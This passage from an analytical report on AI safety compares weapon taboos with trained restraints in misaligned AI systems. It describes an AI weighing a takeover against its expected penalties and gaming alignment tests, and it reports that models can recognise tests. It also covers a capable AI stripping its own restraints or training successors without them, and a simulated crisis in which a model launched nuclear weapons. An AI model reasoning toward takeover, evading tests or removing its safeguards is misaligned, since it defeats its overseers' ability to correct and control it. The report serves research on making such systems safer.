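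### After a violation

In October 2013, two months after the sarin attack on Ghouta, Price (2013) wrote that the attack was reinforcing the taboo, because both sides denied using gas and the outcry was widespread. Most of the Syrian war's chemical attacks came later. Price (2019), in *Syria and the Chemical Weapons Taboo*, still found no overall erosion, based on the nature of the violations, the reactions of other states, how well belief matched practice, and how firmly institutions supported the norm. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Erosion of the Norm of Using Chemical Weapons* (2025) concludes that the ban is eroding fast, and names Russia, Syria and North Korea as violators.

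Part of this disagreement is about what to measure. Governments can continue to judge one another by a norm that does little to restrain those who break it. E-International Relations' *Syria and the Future of the Chemical Weapon Taboo* notes that many commentators thought the norm had withstood Ghouta, even though the threatened airstrikes never came and prosecutions looked unlikely. If the norm counts as intact even when no one punishes a violation, it's hard to say what would show that it had broken.

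A more useful test is what violators did next. Iraq faced mild condemnation and no penalty, and went on to gas its own towns. Assad's attacks became rare after the missile strikes of 2017 and 2018, though by then he also needed gas less. Russia has faced condemnation and limited sanctions, and Ukraine's count of incidents is still rising, though more slowly. These cases suggest that punishment matters more than condemnation, but there are only three, and each has another possible explanation.

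Price quotes Rex Tillerson, the American secretary of state, who justified the 2017 strike by saying that Assad's unanswered attacks were "normalizing" chemical weapons. Price says he cannot imagine more powerful evidence of the norm's importance for other would-be violators. This overstates the effect on Assad, whose forces attacked Douma with chlorine exactly a year after the strike. Enforcement may also harm the people it is supposed to help. The book *Syria and the chemical weapons taboo* argues that applying the taboo to Syria made the crisis worse.

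The First World War is still the best example of a rule recovering after being broken. Armies violated the Hague declaration against poison gas on an enormous scale, yet governments agreed on a new ban within seven years of the armistice. They had punished hardly anyone, although the Treaty of Versailles forbade Germany to have gas. A rule can therefore recover with little punishment if enough governments want it back.

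### Answering a first nuclear use

No one knows whether nuclear restraint could recover in the same way. Schelling thought a new attack might revive the horror of Hiroshima and make nuclear weapons even harder to use. But he also thought a few small weapons, used carefully on troops, might work so well that they came to look like a blessing. The outcome could depend on how other states responded.

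The case for a nuclear reply rests on deterrence. If the attacker wins its war and suffers only sanctions, other governments will learn that using nuclear weapons works. Goddard and Larkin recount that Jim Mattis, then the American defense secretary, argued in 2018 for being able to "respond in kind" to a limited nuclear attack. Schelling also observed that governments like to answer an offense with the same kind of act, partly because the offender then understands what the punishment is for.

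The opposing argument is that a nuclear reprisal might restore deterrence but would weaken the taboo by confirming that nuclear weapons are a normal instrument of policy. On this view, the way to save the taboo is to respond with conventional force, economic penalties and diplomatic isolation.

The taboo, as Tannenwald defines it, covers only first use, so a reprisal would not break it. But the record of gas suggests that reprisals in kind can still weaken restraint. Britain retaliated with gas after the chlorine attack at Ypres, and gas became routine for the rest of the war. When the United States responded to sarin with cruise missiles instead, gas attacks eventually became rarer.

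Syria is an imperfect precedent because it could not seriously hurt the United States. A state that had used nuclear weapons could respond to a conventional attack by using more of them, and that danger would grow with the force of the attack. Still, a conventional reply would leave one violator instead of two, and other governments could go on treating the violation as a crime. Such a reply seems better for the taboo if it can deny the attacker what it wanted. If it can't, governments would have to choose between protecting the taboo and restoring deterrence.

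### A small and biased sample

The table has sixteen rows but far fewer independent cases. Five rows concern the United States, where officials knew what their predecessors had done. Most rows also involve several causes of restraint.

Price and Tannenwald think it is a mistake to separate these causes, since the norm may have produced some of the others. That is often plausible, but it makes it hard to test their claim that the taboos were necessary for the pattern of non-use, since nobody can observe the same wars without the taboos. They admit they did not study weapons that never acquired a taboo. Their example is the machine gun, which both sides in the First World War would have been better off giving up. Without such comparisons, it is hard to tell what made a taboo on gas possible.

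Survival also biases the nuclear record. If a superpower crisis had ended in all-out war, there might be no historians to study it, so the peaceful end of the known crises is weaker evidence of their safety than it seems. The bias is much smaller for limited strikes on weaker enemies, because plenty of historians would probably have survived an atomic attack in Korea or Vietnam. The restraint in those wars is therefore better evidence.

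Even without this bias, eighty-one years is a short record. Suppose that the chance of a nuclear attack had been the same every year, and call it p. The chance of getting from 1945 to 2026 without one is

(1 − p)⁸¹

which stays above 5 percent until p reaches about 3.6 percent. The record therefore can't rule out a risk of that size, and at that rate the chance of another sixty years without an attack would be only about one in nine.

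In 1960 the novelist C. P. Snow called thermonuclear war within a decade a "mathematical certainty" unless the nuclear powers drastically cut their arsenals. He was wrong, but Tannenwald accepts that luck played some part, and Schelling could not decide whether to call the outcome an achievement or good fortune.

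## What carries over to AI systems with hostile aims

Most work on AI safety tries to give AI systems the aims that their developers intend. Some researchers also ask what developers should do in case this fails. A misaligned AI that wanted to hurt people, carried out its threats or sought destructive conflicts would be even worse than one that ignored people or bargained with them. Developers might therefore train a few narrow restraints into their systems, hoping that these survive even if the systems' other aims turn out hostile.

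The researchers who make these proposals reason mostly from how AI systems learn and bargain. The comparison with gas and nuclear weapons and the use of the inequality B > R + C + M for AI systems are this report's own inferences.

### Traits to prefer in a misaligned AI

Lukas Finnveden, a researcher on AI risk, has drawn up a list of traits that would make a misaligned AI less dangerous to others. The main ones are:

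- It has no spite. A mild wish for retribution might be acceptable if it deterred bad behavior without escalating conflicts.
- Each additional unit of resources matters less to it than the last, which weakens its motive to overthrow anyone.
- It reasons about decisions in a way that favors cooperation, for example by treating its own choice as evidence of what similar agents will choose.
- It cares about people a little. An AI that wanted the resources of the whole universe could leave humanity the solar system at almost no cost to itself.

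Finnveden thinks some of these traits may be easier to instill than a full set of human values, because they are simple enough for some kinds of training to produce them without a precise target. But developers can't safely rehearse a situation in which humans have lost control, so a trait might appear in every test and still be missing if that happens.

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works to prevent powerful AI from causing enormous suffering, takes a similar view. The group writes in its *Model Persona Research Agenda* that "alignment is not a binary question," and it would rather misaligned AI systems were indifferent to people than malicious. It thinks powerful AI systems with traits such as sadism could bring about something much worse than the loss of everything valuable.

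In *The importance of AI character* (2026), William MacAskill and Tom Davidson suggest that restraint could also make a takeover less likely. They argue that developers might find it easier to train a preference against AIs holding power than a preference for one very specific outcome. They also recommend giving a system several independent safety traits, so that the failure of one need not be catastrophic.

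Only some of these traits are narrow restraints in the strict sense, meaning refusals to do one kind of thing. A trained refusal is one, and it adds to M, the AI's internalized aversion. Lack of spite and diminishing returns instead lower B, what the AI stands to gain.

### Spite and threats

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* defines a spiteful agent as one that, at least under some conditions, wants to frustrate others' preferences as an end in itself. Its spite may be directed at everyone, at one group, or at those it thinks have wronged it. Spite raises B, as any hostility does. It also makes war more likely, because a spiteful agent minds less when a conflict destroys resources on both sides.

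Training could produce spite even though no developer wants it. If developers keep whichever of two competing agents scores higher, an agent gains as much by lowering its rival's score by a point as by raising its own by a point. A reputation for spite can also help an agent, because others give way more readily to one they expect to carry out its threats, however much that harms it. Training may therefore favor agents that really would carry them out. A model that learns from human examples may copy people who retaliate when it does them no good. Or it may learn to punish for a good reason and then overdo it, as people do when they take revenge that deters nobody.

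Some remedies require little effort. Developers could score agents on their own results instead of their rank, and replace some zero-sum games with cooperative tasks that teach the same skills. They would still have to distinguish spite from reasonable punishment, because an AI that never punished anyone would be easy to exploit. The Center on Long-Term Risk accepts that an aligned AI might get worse deals if others saw it as less spiteful, but expects this effect to be small.

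Timing is a harder problem, because a misaligned system may at some point understand its training well enough to behave well only to be deployed. From then on, rewarding good behavior would no longer change its real aims. Developers would have to influence the simpler motives it forms earlier, and those motives would have to carry over into its final aims. The Center on Long-Term Risk is not confident that this is possible, but thinks current knowledge does not rule it out.

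### Paying a risk-averse AI

*Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), from the research organization Forethought, proposes that developers pay AI systems for their work and let them spend the money on whatever they value, subject to safety checks. A misaligned AI, such as one that wants only to make paperclips, would then have something to lose by rebelling.

The price depends on the AI's attitude to risk. Suppose it thinks it has a 50 percent chance of taking over the universe and values resources in direct proportion to their quantity. Developers would have to offer it more than half the universe. Forethought therefore wants developers to train AI systems to value each extra dollar less than the last, following a formula such as

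u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars and u is how much it values that wealth. The value can never exceed 1, and $1,000 already brings it to 0.99995, so the whole universe is worth hardly more to this AI than $1,000.

Let p be the AI's estimate of its chance of winning a rebellion, and q its estimate of the chance that humans will keep a promise to pay it x dollars. If it gets nothing when a rebellion fails or humans break the promise, it will cooperate when

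q(1 − e^(−0.01x)) > p

or, solving for x,

x > −100 ln(1 − p/q)

With p at 50 percent and q at 51 percent, $394 is enough, or about 10 cents a day when spread over time. An AI 10,000 times less risk-averse would need about $3.94 million, or around $1,000 a day. Forethought thinks this could still be worth paying for the work of a very capable system.

The formula has a solution only if the AI thinks the chance that humans will pay (q) is greater than its own chance of winning (p). An AI that puts q at 95 percent and p at 90 percent will accept about $295. If p rises to 96 percent, no payment is enough. Forethought accepts that its proposal fails for an AI that is nearly certain of success, but replies that weaker systems will come first, and that developers could pay those systems to reveal their misalignment and help make later ones safe.

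Another difficulty is that developers can train an AI only on small gambles and must hope it will treat an attempt to take over the world the same way. Forethought suggests training on prizes below $1,000 and testing on prizes of up to $100,000. It reports that in early experiments, caution learned at low stakes carried over substantially, though imperfectly, to astronomically high stakes. The choices at those high stakes were hypothetical, because nobody can safely offer a model real ones.

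### Firm rules in Claude's constitution

Anthropic trains its Claude models on a document it calls a constitution. In January 2026 it replaced an earlier list of principles with a version that mostly explains why Claude should behave in certain ways. Anthropic thinks a model has to understand a principle to apply it in new situations. But it kept some "hard constraints" against especially high-stakes behaviors, because bright-line rules can make a model more predictable and easier to test.

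Azar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that one of these constraints forbids helping with biological weapons. According to Semafor's *Anthropic vows to protect humanity with AI ‘constitution’* (2026), Claude also must not "kill or disempower" humanity.

A hard constraint could help if Claude's other values turned out bad. It does not depend on weighing costs and benefits, so a model with a badly mistaken idea of the good should still refuse to do what the constraint forbids. Anthropic also wants Claude to generally put human oversight ahead of its own ethical judgment, because training may have given the model mistaken beliefs or flawed values that people need to be able to correct.

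But the constraints and the broader values come from the same training process. Azar notes that Anthropic uses the constitution directly in training, including to generate examples and rank the model's answers. Shany, in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, complains that the document contains little about how this works. Readers therefore can't tell whether the constraints would survive an error that corrupted the other values.

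### The inequality at two levels of power

Suppose a hostile AI is considering an act that its developers trained it never to commit, such as a mass killing. R is now the expected harm to the AI from people or other AI systems that fight back or shut it down. C is the expected loss of pay, access and trust if someone finds out.

The numbers here are invented. While the AI is weak, it has a 0.9 chance of being stopped, which would mean a loss of 50, and a 0.9 chance of a penalty of 20. Once it is strong enough to win outright and hide what it does, both chances fall to 0.02.

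| AI system | B | R | C | M | R + C + M | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, slight aversion | 30 | 45 | 18 | 5 | 68 | Restraint |
| Weak, no aversion | 30 | 45 | 18 | 0 | 63 | Restraint |
| Strong, slight aversion | 30 | 1 | 0.4 | 5 | 6.4 | Commits the act |
| Strong, firm aversion | 30 | 1 | 0.4 | 40 | 41.4 | Restraint |
| Strong, slight aversion, has another way to get what it wants | 4 | 1 | 0.4 | 5 | 6.4 | Restraint |
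| Strong, firm aversion, spiteful | 60 | 1 | 0.4 | 40 | 41.4 | Commits the act |

The two weak systems behave identically, so developers could not tell by watching them which one had an aversion. The difference appears only when the AI becomes strong, and by then it may be too late to retrain it. The aversion has to be at least 28.6 to hold back a strong AI that gains 30 from the act. Claude Opus 4.6 showed a similar pattern in Touchent's simulated crisis, where it refused to launch nuclear weapons for a small advantage but usually launched when it could not win otherwise.

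More power could also lower B, as in the fifth row, because a stronger AI has more ways to reach its goals. This is only mildly reassuring, since the other ways might be just as bad for people. American forces in Vietnam used no nuclear weapons but caused enormous destruction with conventional bombs.

Tests of M can also be misleading. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that when a company reports good scores on alignment tests, it is hard to know whether training made the model safer or only taught it to do well on the tests. In the table, a weak AI with no aversion has a strong incentive to pass such tests.

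Recent assessments of Anthropic's models show how much current safety depends on the models' limited capabilities. In October 2026 METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which examined Anthropic's claim that its models posed little risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as of July. The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to safeguards or alignment training, and found Anthropic's report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment. They based the review on Anthropic's internal report alone. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, but it redacted nothing.

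Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also relies partly on the models' weakness. It first claims that the models are unlikely to be very good at acting undetected. One limitation it lists is that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

If models are safe mainly because their capabilities are limited, that reassurance weakens as they improve. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, this time from AI that speeds up AI research. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

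### What states and AI systems have in common

States with very hostile aims have still held back from using particular weapons. In World War II, Germany did not use gas in battle even while fighting a war of extermination, so we should not assume that a misaligned AI would be willing to do everything harmful. But fear explains most of Germany's restraint, so it is a good precedent only for an AI that still has something to fear.

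There is much less evidence that a malicious actor can have an internalized aversion. Leahy and Henderson found gas repugnant and wanted to defeat their enemies, but neither was malicious in the way that people fear a misaligned AI might be. Hitler, Saddam Hussein and Assad were malicious in that way, and none of them showed a clear aversion to gas as such. The history of these weapons therefore provides little precedent for researchers who hope to combine bad values with one firm scruple.

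A better reason for hope is that some restraints require giving up very little. Armies could give up gas partly because artillery could do most of what gas did. An AI that wants paperclips would gain nothing from torturing people, so it should refrain even if it has little or no aversion to torture. This is a strong argument for working to prevent spite in AI systems, because a spiteful AI would gain a lot from cruelty.

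Such restraints may also lose developers little business. MacAskill and Davidson consider the objection that competition will decide what AI systems are like, because companies have to build what customers and armies want. They accept that competition limits developers' choices, but reply that it puts little pressure on how a system behaves in rare situations, such as a constitutional crisis, even though that behavior could matter enormously. Few customers would switch to another company because its AI was more willing to commit atrocities.

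Clear limits should help too. Schelling thought the armies of the Second World War could settle on "no gas" because the rule left nothing to interpret. A ban on helping with biological weapons has some of this clarity, and developers can test it more easily than an instruction to avoid excessive harm.

### One decisive chance

Governments expect to go on dealing with one another. Suppose that breaking a taboo costs a state 2 units of goodwill a year, and that each year there is a 95 percent chance that the relationship will continue into the next. The expected cost is

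2 + 2(0.95) + 2(0.95)² + … = 2/(1 − 0.95) = 40

If breaking the taboo put the state in complete control, it would no longer need anyone's goodwill, and its loss from breaking the taboo would fall to 2 or less. No government that held back gas or nuclear weapons could have gained complete control by using them. The United States came closest, during its nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949, but it had few bombs and still had to deal with allies and voters. An AI that could take over the world would have no such constraints afterwards.

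One reply is that the AI may not know whether an opportunity to take over is real. Forethought points out that any such opportunity might be a test, and that monitors might be watching. If developers staged 99 convincing fakes for every real opportunity, and the AI couldn't tell them apart, it would have to expect a 99 percent chance of being caught. R and C would then stay high even for a system that could win. This depends on fooling a very capable system, and Anthropic admits in its report that its models may recognize tests more often than the company believes.

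Hostile AI systems of similar strength could also keep one another in check through fear of retaliation, as the armies of the Second World War did with poison gas. But that kind of restraint protects those who can retaliate. Germany did not gas British soldiers in that war, but it gassed prisoners, whom nobody would retaliate to defend. Hostile AI systems could likewise settle on limits among themselves that left people unprotected.

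Hostile AI systems also lack domestic opposition. Many people have to take part in a gas attack, and some of them may object. Churchill's chiefs of staff talked him out of one, and German officers resisted plans to abandon the Geneva Protocol. Copies of the same AI model share the same training, so if one copy is willing to take part in an attack, the others probably are too. A separately trained AI that monitored the copies might supply some of the missing opposition, as long as they could not win it over.

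### Restraint that training can remove

Outsiders can't easily remove a state's restraint, because it depends on many people and habits, but an AI's restraint comes from training, and more training can undo it. MacAskill and Davidson note that users can often get around a model's character by retraining it, rewriting its instructions or splitting a forbidden task into harmless-looking parts. A company under pressure might also remove a restraint, as a government might quietly revise its nuclear doctrine.

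Developers can deliberately install a restraint and copy it into every instance of a model, which states have never been able to do with their leaders. Eisenhower did not inherit Truman's aversion to the bomb, and no procedure could have given it to him.

A capable AI might also change itself, or train a successor without the restraint. The Center on Long-Term Risk expects preferences to last longer than other features of an AI's behavior, because an agent usually tries to protect what it values. By that reasoning, an AI that wanted not to hurt people would try to preserve that preference. If the restraint were only a reflex that got in the way of the AI's aims, the AI would have reason to remove it.

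Forethought makes a related argument for its kind of risk aversion. The preferences are consistent, although they look foolish to most people because an AI with them would take a 51 percent chance of $394 over a 50 percent chance of the universe. Nobody can exploit the AI with a series of trades that it accepts one by one but that together leave it worse off. Forethought concludes that an AI reflecting on these preferences would have no obvious reason to abandon them.

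### When a good persona disappears

Restraint in a language model may depend on the rest of its character. *A Case for Model Persona Research* describes a persona as a bundle of traits that tend to occur together in the texts a model learns from. When later training brings out some traits in the bundle, the others tend to appear too, even if nobody trained for them.

The best-known example is emergent misalignment, in which narrow training leads to broad bad behavior. Forethought recounts that Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code, and that the models then also acted deceptively, gave malicious advice and produced text wishing for the destruction of civilization. Forethought is not sure why this happens. One possible explanation is that a malicious character would write insecure code, so the training led the models to behave like such a character in general. Milder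 training can have a similar effect. *A Case for Model Persona Research* mentions models that sometimes turned evil after developers trained them on unpopular tastes in art and design.

The comparison with states has a serious problem, because a language model's restraint may depend on its not being hostile. Hitler's hostility and Germany's restraint in using gas had different causes, so the hostility could persist without undermining the restraint. In a language model, refusing to commit atrocities may be part of a decent persona. If training replaced that persona with a malicious one, the refusal could disappear just when developers needed it.

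Training for restraint could also have side effects. Forethought asks which characters in a model's training texts avoid risks. It suggests that some are unambitious and easily satisfied, which might be fine, while others are timid or full of regret. It recommends experiments to find out which kind of character the training would produce.

Developers can also use these links between traits to make models safer. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained fairly small language models from scratch and varied the text about AI in their training data. For one model, they added millions of synthetic documents, about 1 percent of the training text, in which AI systems behaved well in high-stakes situations. They then tested the models on thousands of scenarios that offered a choice between a good action and a bad one.

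| Training text | Bad choices in scenarios like those in the added documents | Bad choices in other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples therefore helped more than removing bad ones, and it also helped in situations that the added documents did not cover. Much of the advantage remained after later safety training. When Tice and colleagues told the safety-trained models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on the good examples chose badly 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the ordinary model. Oddly, the model trained on documents about badly behaved AI also did better than the ordinary one after safety training.

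These results are encouraging for alignment in general, but they can't show whether one restraint would survive as a backup in a model that had otherwise turned malicious, because the scores combine deception, power-seeking and other bad behavior. A more direct experiment would train a model to refuse one kind of act, make it broadly malicious with something like the insecure-code training, and then count how often it still refused.

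Developers might also try adding stories to the training data about hostile characters who refuse to cross one particular line, so that a model that takes on a hostile persona would keep the same restraint. This idea is the report's own and is untested. It might backfire, because more stories about hostile characters could make a model more likely to imitate them.

Personas may matter less in future systems. *A Case for Model Persona Research* concedes that heavy training on results could produce some tendencies regardless of persona, and that a superintelligent AI might have a character unlike any human's. The case for persona research therefore rests partly on the assumption that the first dangerous systems will resemble today's.

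### Whether a fixed rule would hold

The philosopher D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, doubts that moral rules would make an AI safe. Deontology is a family of moral theories that judge an act mainly by the kind of act it is, not by its overall results. Many versions treat causing harm as much worse than failing to provide a benefit. D'Alessandro shows how an AI could conclude from this that creating people is wrong, since anyone who is born will suffer some pain. If it expected humans to use it to help create an enormous future population, it might kill or disable everyone alive now to avoid taking part.

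An absolute ban on serious harm does not easily solve the problem. Almost every act has some tiny chance of causing such harm, so a strict ban would leave the AI unable to do anything. Developers could allow acts below some level of risk, but any threshold would be arbitrary, and the AI would still need a way to choose when every option exceeded it.

Small risks also add up, as they did over the many turns of the simulated crises. If a rule allows any act with at most a 1 percent chance of disaster, an AI that takes 100 acts with independent 1 percent risks has a 63 percent chance of causing at least one disaster.

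The argument about future populations is weaker against a narrow restraint than against a complete moral theory. D'Alessandro discusses systems that judge almost everything they do by moral principles, whereas a rule against killing people gives an AI no reason to prevent births. D'Alessandro also argues that safety should come before morality when the two conflict and the risks are catastrophic, which supports choosing a plain safety rule over an ambitious ethical theory. The difficulty with risk remains, but it is smaller for a ban on deliberate acts, such as knowingly helping to make a biological weapon, than for a ban on every act that might cause harm.

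The rule would also need to forbid violations meant to prevent worse ones. Some philosophers think a person may violate a few rights now to avoid violating more later, and D'Alessandro shows how an AI could use this reasoning to justify a massacre. The reservations to the Geneva Protocol left a similar exception, which Aziz used to excuse Iraq's attacks, and a clever AI could probably find more convincing justifications.

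Even if a rule has no exceptions, a hostile AI would look for harmful acts that the rule doesn't cover. Assad's forces did this when they switched from sarin to chlorine. Giving the AI an aversion to the harm itself might prevent this, because the AI would then use its intelligence to check its plans for that harm instead of searching for loopholes. But an AI with that aversion already has some good values, and the backup is supposed to work when training has failed to instill them. Removing spite is less demanding, because an AI that gets nothing out of hurting people has no reason to look for loopholes unless hurting them is useful for something else.
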